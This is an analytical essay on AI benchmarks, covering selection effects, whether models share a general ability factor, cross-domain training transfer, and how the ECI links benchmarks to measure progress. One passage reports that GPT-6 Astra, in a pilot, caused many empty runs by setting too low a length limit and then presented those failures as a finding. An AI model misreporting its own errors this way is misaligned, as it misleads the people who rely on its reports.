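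Benchmark builders want tasks that are easy to grade. A computer can check a number or run a program, but judging a research plan takes an expert's time. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the organisation's benchmark builders describe how this affects their work. One of their benchmarks includes only unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions can be verified. In another, MirrorCode, a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. This task is more precise than most real assignments, because the model can compare its output with the original's without limit, so the remaining work is always fairly clear.

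Benchmarks favor gradable tasks, which tend to be precisely specified, and this shared feature can raise the correlations between scores in different subjects. Suppose skill in maths and skill in coding correlate 0.5, and 30 percent of the variance in each score comes from a separate ability to handle precisely specified tasks, with the rest coming from skill in the subject. The two benchmarks then correlate 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Favoring gradable tasks also hides a dimension of ability, because precise tasks can't show how well models handle vague ones.

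Benchmark builders also look for tasks that current models can do only some of the time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks are often calibrated to show progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people. Scores on such benchmarks will tend to rise with model release date, and therefore to correlate with each other. Skills that all current models have, or all lack, are left out of the data because they don't distinguish one model from another.

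Very hard benchmarks do get published, but they add little to a factor analysis at first. On one set of 240 paid freelance projects, released in 2025, the best of six agents completed six projects (2.5 percent) to an acceptable standard, and chance alone could easily change that count by two or three. Scores like these correlate weakly with scores on other benchmarks, even if the underlying skill is closely related to general capability.

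Demand also affects which tasks benchmarks include. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of professional work. Its makers chose domains where they expect the strongest models to have the most impact, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. Another recent benchmark takes its tasks only from duties that workers said they want to hand over to an AI agent. Once a benchmark matters commercially, developers train for it. If they all train for the same benchmarks, the scores rise together, and skills that nobody measures may fall behind.

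One kind of selection works in the opposite direction. Builders have a reason to look for weaknesses, because a benchmark on which the best models do badly attracts attention. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says in the podcast that any useful task a model still fails after half a day of trying could become a benchmark. Looking for such failures can uncover a real dimension that the usual exams miss.

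Keeping only the questions that one model gets wrong can also make equally capable models look unequal. Suppose models A and B both answer 60 percent of a pool of questions correctly, and the builders keep only the questions that A gets wrong. A scores zero on the remaining questions, while B still scores 60 percent if the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

Badly made benchmarks also lower correlations. Epoch AI (2025) found that OSWorld, a test of computer use, relies on simple tasks and that success often depends on how a model interprets ambiguous instructions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize a later batch of reviews in which Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. So it isn't obvious whether selection makes the general factor look too strong or too weak overall.

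### Tests that people find easy

The clearest case of a missing dimension comes from an attempt to place people on the ECI's scale. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and close to guessing on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can fit both orders of difficulty. In August 2026, researchers who had rebuilt the index with human scores avoided this problem by leaving out eight benchmarks that are easy for people. They then put the eight back and fitted four abilities instead of one.

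Their model extends the item response curve. The expected score of a test-taker on a benchmark is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

where c is the score from guessing, the θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the a's are the benchmark's loadings on them, and b is its difficulty. The loadings have to be positive. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

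| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract puzzles) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older exams |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version fitted to the same benchmarks, by about 1,000 ± 33 points on the cross-validation measure. The usual exams alone would not have indicated that people and models differ so much on puzzles.

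But the comparison also includes nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. People and models have opposite profiles on the benchmarks that the researchers had removed, so some of the improvement must come from fitting people's scores. The improvement doesn't show that four axes are needed to describe differences between models. The puzzle axis depends on who takes the tests as well as which benchmarks are included.

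The axes are also estimated from little data. Only 6 percent of the table is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then required that an expert be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. That didn't make the results consistent, so they also assumed that each new release in a model family probably improves on the previous one. With both assumptions, repeated runs produced the same four axes, but runs with three axes still gave different results.

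Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution that described the scores equally well. The axes and the positions of the strongest models stayed the same, but the human groups and 18 older or smaller models moved. On the puzzle axis, the best models are probably above the average person in the majority solution and below in the second, so the solutions differ greatly on the comparison between models and people that the project set out to make.

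The legacy axis may be partly an artifact of when evaluators ran the tests. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024. A current model's position on it therefore comes mostly from the assumption that new releases improve, so the researchers left the axis out of their forecasts.

A gap that benchmark builders expose may also close quickly once developers work on it. The majority solution projected that models would reach expert level on the puzzle axis in spring 2027. Within days, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer, interactive member of the ARC family, with the standard testing software and almost 100 percent with a custom adapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the benchmark's makers as finding that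 the model needed fewer actions than their human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. ARC-AGI-3 wasn't one of the benchmarks that define the puzzle axis, so these results don't refute the projection.

### Can a battery show how much it misses?

Wang (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Blind Spot* that any set of benchmarks can put a lower bound on the number of dimensions of capability, but not an upper bound. He compares a benchmark to an X-ray, which flattens a three-dimensional body into a simpler image. Each model has a position in a space of capabilities, and each benchmark measures models along one direction in that space. If scores on twelve benchmarks vary in five independent directions, models must differ in at least five ways, but they may also differ in many others that none of the twelve measures.

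This is correct for perfectly measured scores. But Wang counts dimensions using effective dimensionality, which noise inflates. Suppose twelve benchmarks all measure a single ability, and half the variance in each benchmark's scores is noise. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.5, and the effective dimensionality is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.25) = 3.2. So an effective dimensionality of 3 doesn't prove that models differ in three ways.

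Wang finds that the effective dimensionality is higher among the top half of models on a leaderboard than among all of them, and takes this as a sign that more dimensions become visible at the frontier. Selecting the top half could produce the same pattern. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the half of the models with the highest averages cuts the variance of the average to 36 percent of its original value but doesn't change how much each model's scores vary across benchmarks. The last column below shows the effect this would have if all benchmarks on a leaderboard were equally correlated, as they would be with a single factor.

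| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Top half | Top half, expected with one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The increases that Wang reports at the frontier are about as large as one factor would produce, so they aren't evidence of structure beyond that factor. Some of that structure is probably real, though, since his second component separates reasoning from knowledge, a split that other studies have also found.

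Wang also calculates an upper bound on how far apart two models could be in the measured directions and still get the same scores. For the top half of the Open LLM Leaderboard, he gets 21.2 standardized units, 123 times the gap between the top two models. This bound is too loose to be useful, because no model in that group lies more than 5.05 units from the average, so no two can be more than 10.1 apart. If the bound were informative, even the best and worst models could get the same scores. The calculation also uses an angle that, by his definition, can't exceed π/2 (about 1.57), but he reports values from 1.88 to 2.10.

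His estimate that the top two models have a 38 to 49 percent chance of being in the wrong order depends on a stronger assumption, that the capabilities the benchmarks don't measure are unrelated to those they do. If that is true, a lead on the benchmarks is no evidence of a lead on the rest, and a small lead can't make the order much more reliable than chance. But the dispute over a general factor is about whether unmeasured capabilities are related to measured ones, and the calculation can't settle that because it assumes they aren't.

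The same applies to Wang's result on coverage. If benchmarks point in random directions, a battery that measures 5 out of 50 dimensions captures on average 10 percent of the variation in capability. But benchmark builders don't choose directions at random. If one dimension holds 60 percent of the variation and the battery measures it well, the battery captures at least 60 percent, however many other dimensions exist. Wang's theorem allows for this case, but we can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

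He does test one assumption, that benchmark scores change linearly with capability. Five principal components predict each of the twelve benchmarks well, with R² between 0.80 and 0.98. But the components are built from those same benchmarks, so the test shows only that the scores are close to linear in one another, not how they depend on unmeasured capabilities.

His most useful evidence is an experiment that doesn't depend on this geometry. He randomly split the twelve benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times, and compared the model rankings from each set. This is a stricter test than removing one benchmark from a battery, because the two sets share no benchmarks. The top model differed in 92 percent of the splits, and on average 2.8 of the top five models changed.

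The two sets of benchmarks rarely ranked the same model first, partly because the leading two models were only 0.07 standardized units apart. Still, an average of 2.2 models were in the top five on both sets, compared with 0.2 if the sets had ranked the 148 models independently, so the rankings shared some signal even at the top. Because the benchmarks were split at random, each set usually covered a similar mix of subjects. The experiment therefore can't show how well sets with different content would agree.

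### Rating the demands of each task

The ADeLe Team proposes starting from the tasks instead of the correlations. Its method, published in *Nature* in 2026, lists 18 demands that a question can make, including attention, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of different sciences. Each demand has a written scale, which raters use to score questions. The team then measures how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives the model a profile of 18 abilities. Unlike in factor analysis, adding other models doesn't change the scale.

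The team also used the ratings to compare the demands that 14 benchmarks are claimed to test with those their questions were found to test. It scored each benchmark by dividing the number of demands on both lists by the number on either. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40 percent, MMLU-Pro scored 17 percent, and nine of the 14 scored zero. This measure is harsh, since every extra demand in a benchmark's questions lowers its score. But the results show that a battery with many subject names may cover fewer distinct skills than the names suggest, or different ones.

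The team argues that factor analysis works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling diverse tests. Neither is true of AI. A capability that most models of a generation share, or that most of them lack, won't appear as a factor. As evidence, the team notes that earlier studies found conflicting numbers of factors.

The point about shared or missing capabilities is sound, but the conflicting counts are weaker evidence than the team suggests, since much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Models can also have one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, meaning uneven across tasks, though the team considers these two beliefs inconsistent. A general factor that accounts for half to four fifths of the variance leaves enough unexplained for profiles to be quite uneven.

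The criticism applies to the ECI too, since its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Lee reported an ECI of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart reported 166 in the October newsletter. New results for the model or a refit of the scale could explain the change. The change is as large as the gap Lee reported between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so small differences on the index shouldn't carry much weight.

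To test their method, the researchers used the profiles of 15 models to predict which questions each would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.80 on new ones. This small drop suggests that the ratings capture something general about what makes questions hard.

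But it doesn't show that models differ in 18 ways. The test takes one model at a time and compares its results on different questions. Even if models differed only in general strength, ratings that identified the harder questions would predict each model's successes well. The method also depends on the team's own list of demands, although the team says the initial choice matters little as long as analysts check which demands predict success. And a profile can cover only what the questions test. If no benchmark requires a model to work with a client for a month, rating the questions won't show how well it would do.

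### Tests on real work

Several groups have tried to make benchmarks more like real jobs. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses tasks from many occupations, but each task is a self-contained project. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that the test leaves out what happens between projects, such as attending meetings and building trust with clients.

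Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results against the standards it sets for employees. In the first round, in October 2026, six models did 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

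Even this test involves some selection by difficulty. Epoch AI removed a task that involved making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. That is reasonable for tracking what remains to be automated, but the average then leaves out a skill that models have.

The second round tested newer versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the key findings in research tasks. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

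A gap of 17 points between models with the same ECI shows that the index misses something Epoch AI cares about, but not that it is a poor guide to real work in general. Suppose the ECI and the work scores correlate 0.9 across models, and the work scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (both figures are invented). Two models with the same ECI would typically differ by about 12 points at work, and roughly one such pair in six would differ by 17 or more. With only 11 tasks, as in October, a few unusual results could also account for much of the gap.

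The two models came out in the opposite order on GDPx, another test of professional work, which has 206 tasks in 11 domains. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they judged it bad at software engineering. The results depend on which work the testers choose and how they grade it, so "real work" isn't a single missing dimension that favours one of the two models.

The difference may lie in how much each task leaves for the model to work out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to see what the user wants. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits the pattern in Epoch AI's first round, where models had most trouble with open-ended tasks. Testing this explanation would require giving models the same assignments in two versions, one with exact instructions and one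 with the kind of brief an employee would get. If models ranked differently on the two versions, benchmarks that favor gradable tasks would be missing a real dimension of capability.

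## Does a shared factor mean that models have one underlying ability?

A general factor (*g*) can summarize test scores without causing them. A consumer price index rises when most prices rise, but it doesn't cause the increases, and *g* could be a similar index. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls a factor "reflective" if it causes test performance and "formative" if it results from test performance. Krakauer likewise separates psychometric *g*, the first component of scores on a test battery, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Factor analysis can establish only psychometric *g*, because different causes can produce the same correlations.

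### Three explanations from human psychology

Spearman attributed the correlations to a single cause, which he called mental energy. Later researchers proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size instead. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on the origin of *g*, and *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this lack of agreement as the main criticism of the single-cause explanation.

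In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) showed that the correlations don't require a single cause. He made up ten "tests" from 145 dice. Each test's score was the total of a fixed set of dice, and two tests correlated because some dice counted towards both. If one test uses n₁ dice, another uses n₂, and they share s, their correlation is s / √(n₁n₂).

Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each, and none counted towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although there wasn't one. Thomson estimated that it would take more than 1,000 boys to distinguish his correlations from those of a true general factor. He concluded only that the correlations couldn't establish whether general ability exists.

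Thomson chose the overlaps between these tests by hand. *A Gaggle of g's* recounts the history of his later theory, in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, or "bonds". Random samples are enough to produce a strong factor. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test draws equally on a random 60 of them. Two tests then share 36 skills on average, so they correlate at about 36 / 60 = 0.6, with most correlations falling between 0.52 and 0.68 by chance. Across ten such tests, the first component would account for about 64 percent of the variance. Yet the chance that a particular skill enters all ten tests is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent, so on average fewer than one of the 100 skills is common to all of them.

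If tests draw on different shares of the skills, p₁ and p₂, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂), the same as a single factor with loadings of √p would produce. Broad tests should therefore have the highest loadings, but some very narrow human tests also load highly on *g*, which is a standard objection to Thomson's theory. Similarly, in AI data, GPQA Diamond, a set of self-contained science questions, has a higher weight in Epoch AI's first component than SWE-bench Verified, which requires models to navigate real software projects. Gaps in the data may explain part of that difference.

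Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed another explanation in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*: skills help each other grow. They compare the mind to a lake, where clean water, plants and fish may all do well together because each supports the others, without any general lake factor. In their model, skill i has a level xᵢ that changes over time as

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

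The first term makes the skill grow along an S-shaped curve towards its own limit, Kᵢ, at a speed set by aᵢ. The second adds the help it gets from the other skills, where Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j contributes to skill i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose each person has five skills whose limits are unrelated and equally variable, and every M is 0.15. Solving the five equations gives a correlation of 0.59 between any two skills and a first component that accounts for 67 percent of the variance.

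There is some evidence that abilities reinforce each other in people. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites research in which gains in vocabulary led to gains on matrix puzzles, and vice versa. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutual reinforcement is the whole explanation, looking for *g* in genes or the brain is useless. But all three explanations could be partly right.

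### The deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham raised the same question about AI in Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores. He describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything.

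AI history has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo played go better than any person but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark correlations can be identical in the contingent and deep worlds. Suppose that in the contingent world, 70 percent of the variance in each benchmark's scores comes from a developer's overall effort on its model, and 30 percent from the priority it gives to that benchmark's subject. If priorities for different subjects are unrelated, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.7. They would also correlate at 0.7 in the deep world if 70 percent of the variance came from the one underlying ability and 30 percent from the peculiarities of each benchmark.

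Burnham takes the borderline "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that gains in one area carry over only partly to others. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence, though they could be buying such data even if training on it improves many other skills. Burnham suggests checking whether an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for correlates with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

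Krakauer asks whether the AI factor reflects a shared mechanism, such as the architecture that most language models use, or only shared training text. He subtracted the first component from scores in two periods and checked whether the remaining correlations had the same signs in both. Four of six did, which he reads as partial support for a mechanism. But all four were negative, and the subtraction tends to produce negative correlations anyway, so this is weak evidence.

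### Training in one domain and testing in others

Researchers can learn more from experiments than from correlations, because they can improve one skill and see what happens to the rest. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They trained it on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

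| Training domain | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

All the scores rose, but very unevenly. Any kind of training raised the maths score by at least 18 points, while only logic training raised the logic score by more than 13. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics, so almost any further training could bring out what it had learned.

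Some of the apparent transfer may not involve reasoning. On GPQA, the science test, guessing gives 25 percent, but the untrained model scored only 8 to 11 percent. Maths training raised its score to 20 percent and logic training to 22 percent, both still worse than guessing. The model probably just learned to give an answer in the required form more often.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time. Scores in maths, coding and science improved with training in other domains, but scores in logic, predicting what a program does, and reading tables improved mainly with training in the same domain. Even in maths and coding, training in other domains improved scores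 much less on the harder tests than on the easier ones.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six domains together. It scored 39 percent on zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. Three other models built on the same base but trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1 percent or less, so developers who wanted this skill had to train for it.

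Training that improves a model in one domain can also make it worse in another. When Cheng and colleagues used only harder maths problems instead of the full training mix, the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but the score on HumanEval, the test of short programming problems, fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) likewise reports that maths training helped with puzzles but often hurt coding. In a further experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on science and then on maths dropped from 38 to 25 percent on GPQA, which is no better than guessing. Training on maths, science and logic together avoided the loss, with scores of 80, 40 and 95 percent respectively. These results fit the contingent account, in which developers get an all-round model by training it on everything.

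How much transfers depends on the training method as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

| Average score | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of full reasoning |
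|---|---|---|---|
| Four maths tests | 28% | 54% | 50% |
| Four other reasoning tests | 30% | 51% | 45% |
| Four tests with little reasoning | 46% | 53% | 21% |

The two methods improved maths by similar amounts, but had opposite effects on the tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. So a higher maths score doesn't have a fixed effect on other skills. The gain in other reasoning is also less general than its average suggests, since about two thirds of it under reinforcement learning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 11 to 65 percent. (The paper gives the average after reinforcement learning as 60 percent, but its four scores average 51.)

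Varied training seems to transfer better. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on visual tasks and found that broad sets of tasks helped in other categories, while narrow ones could teach a default strategy that was wrong elsewhere. In games with several turns, training on the game itself mattered most. *LatentGym* (2026) trained a model on sequences of games that share a hidden pattern, to teach it to adapt from one game to the next. After training on three kinds of game, the model earned 14 percent more reward on a fourth kind than it had before training. When the games were familiar and only the hidden pattern was new, the improvement was 55 percent, though measured on a somewhat different set of games.

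These results rule out the strictest version of the deep world, where developers can't improve one skill without improving all of them, but a general ability could still exist. A person who practises one kind of test gets better at it without becoming more intelligent, and narrow training may have the same effect on a model. The uneven but mostly positive gains are close to what van der Maas and colleagues assume, with M large for some pairs of skills, near zero for others and occasionally negative. But the models were small, and most of the training sets held only a few thousand problems. Leading developers train on far more varied tasks, so their gains may spread further.

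### Giving every model the same preparation

Another way to separate the two accounts is to remove differences in how well developers have prepared their models for a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of the tests when choosing training data, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the data. This isn't cheating, unlike training on the actual test questions, but it can make a model look more capable than an equally capable one that is less prepared.

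They compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, using the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

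Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. As a check, they gave this kind of training to a set of older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than versions without it. This advantage disappeared once both groups received further training.

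Memorized test questions probably don't explain the result. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, where the evaluator checks which answer the model rates most likely to continue the text. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models outscored older ones because they had become better at the format.

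At equal compute, newer models were better at both knowledge questions and maths because developers had prepared them for both, as expected under the contingent account. But after equal preparation, the equation explained 99 percent of the variance in MMLU scores and 96 percent in GSM8K scores, almost entirely through compute. That looks more like the deep world, where one quantity determines both scores.

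Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 models. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 percent. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. If differences in preparation were the only source of the general factor, equalizing preparation should have weakened it.

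The shared dimension seems to come from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted new text from 2025. The models' rankings on this measure before fine-tuning closely matched their benchmark rankings afterward, with an average tau of 0.78. This is the best evidence against the view that the shared dimension is purely contingent, because it shows that models differ in a broad potential that developers don't have to build one benchmark at a time.

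However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such large differences in size strengthen any general factor. Restricting the analysis to Qwen models raised the share to 93 percent, but those also ranged from 500 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and none involved long agent tasks. It is also unclear whether leading commercial models would show the same pattern, since some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

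A strong link between the shared factor and compute also doesn't show that models have one ability. More pretraining might strengthen a single general ability or teach a model more of Thomson's separate skills, and scores would rise together in both cases.

### What happens when priorities change

The evidence suggests that pretraining raises a model's potential broadly, while later training determines how much of that potential shows up in each skill. The general factor in published scores reflects both. All the batteries test models from companies that currently want to improve almost everything, so the factor can be the same in every battery and still depend on those companies' goals.

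In the contingent example above, overall effort accounted for 70 percent of the variance and priorities for 30 percent. If developers specialize and the variance due to priorities triples, the correlation between benchmarks falls from 0.7 to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44. With ten benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance drops from 73 to 49 percent, even though the benchmarks are the same. A change in priorities couldn't have this effect in a deep world.

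The four models that Yang and colleagues produced are an extreme case, resembling the products of four companies with the same starting point and similar budgets but different priorities. Each model is the best in its own domain, and five of the six correlations between their final test scores are negative. The study's design makes negative correlations likely, and real companies also differ in resources, which pushes the correlations up. Still, the result shows that training can raise every score without producing a positive manifold among the resulting models.

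Burnham expects developers to keep improving models in all areas only as long as growth and investment pay for it. Tighter budgets would probably affect some skills more than others. Skills that benefit from almost any training, as maths did in these experiments, might keep improving with the general factor. Those that need their own data, as logic and zebra puzzles did, could stall once developers stopped paying for it, even while a model's overall score kept rising.

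## Does the benchmark mix change the measured speed of AI progress?

Measuring how fast models improve is harder than ranking them, because a point gained in 2023 has to represent as much progress as a point gained in 2026. No single benchmark provides such a scale for long, since the best models often come close to its maximum within a few years or even months. The ECI therefore links benchmarks of different difficulty, so changing the mix can alter the speed the index shows even if the ranking stays the same.

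### How the ECI links benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its discrimination and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory without the guessing rate. It applies here to whole benchmarks, because results on single questions aren't available for many of them. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent.

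Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They estimated every C, D and α together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large parameter values.

An invented example shows how this places two models on one scale when they have no benchmark in common.

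| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | 95% | 50% |
| S | | 73% |

If the old benchmark's difficulty is set to 0 and its discrimination to 1, the formula gives P a capability of 1, Q 2 and R 3. R scores 50 percent on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Q is one unit weaker than R and scores 27 percent, which makes the new benchmark's discrimination 1 as well. S scores 73 percent on the new benchmark, so its capability is 4, three units above P's.

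That distance depends entirely on Q and R, which are both near the top of the old benchmark, where the curve is almost flat. If R had scored 93 percent on the old benchmark instead of 95, its capability would be 2.6. The new benchmark's discrimination would then be 1.7, and S would be at 3.2, only 2.2 units above P. A few wrong answer keys in the old benchmark could change R's score by that much. The real index averages over many such links, which reduces the error, but the links between old and new benchmarks remain its weakest point.

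The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets these two models to 130 and 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. The choice of scale doesn't affect comparisons of speed, because a rate that doubles on one scale also doubles on the other.

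The weight of each benchmark is partly arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make the fit count its errors twice, doubling its weight without any new data. The index already has a case of this. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* currently lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and it has four entries for FrontierMath, with an old and a new version of each of two difficulty levels. When a model has results on both versions, FrontierMath has extra influence on its score.

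According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now also uses Bayesian modelling, so it estimates the uncertainty in each score as part of the fit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the report on this change under November 2026. The trend results below all come from the earlier method.

### The acceleration in 2024

To measure progress, Ho and colleagues used only frontier models, those more capable than any other model at their release. Frontier capability rose by an average of 0.55 units a year. When they fitted two joined straight lines instead of one, the bend fit best at April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as steep.

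The difference matters for forecasts. Over three years, the faster rate adds one unit more than the slower one, a gap larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, counting an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio passed a set threshold. When all models sped up twofold, the method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. With a false-positive rate of 38 percent, a detection is at most 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. The historical ratio was 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 that they applied to it. Their simulated models differed in only one capability, so the 38 percent excludes any false positives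 that a changing mix of skills might cause.

More data has made noise a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with models up to December 2025 and again found a bend in April 2024. Resampling the data gave a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to earlier kinds of model.

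| Analysis | Slower rate per year | Faster rate per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units (about 8 ECI points) | 0.689 units (about 16 points) | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 |
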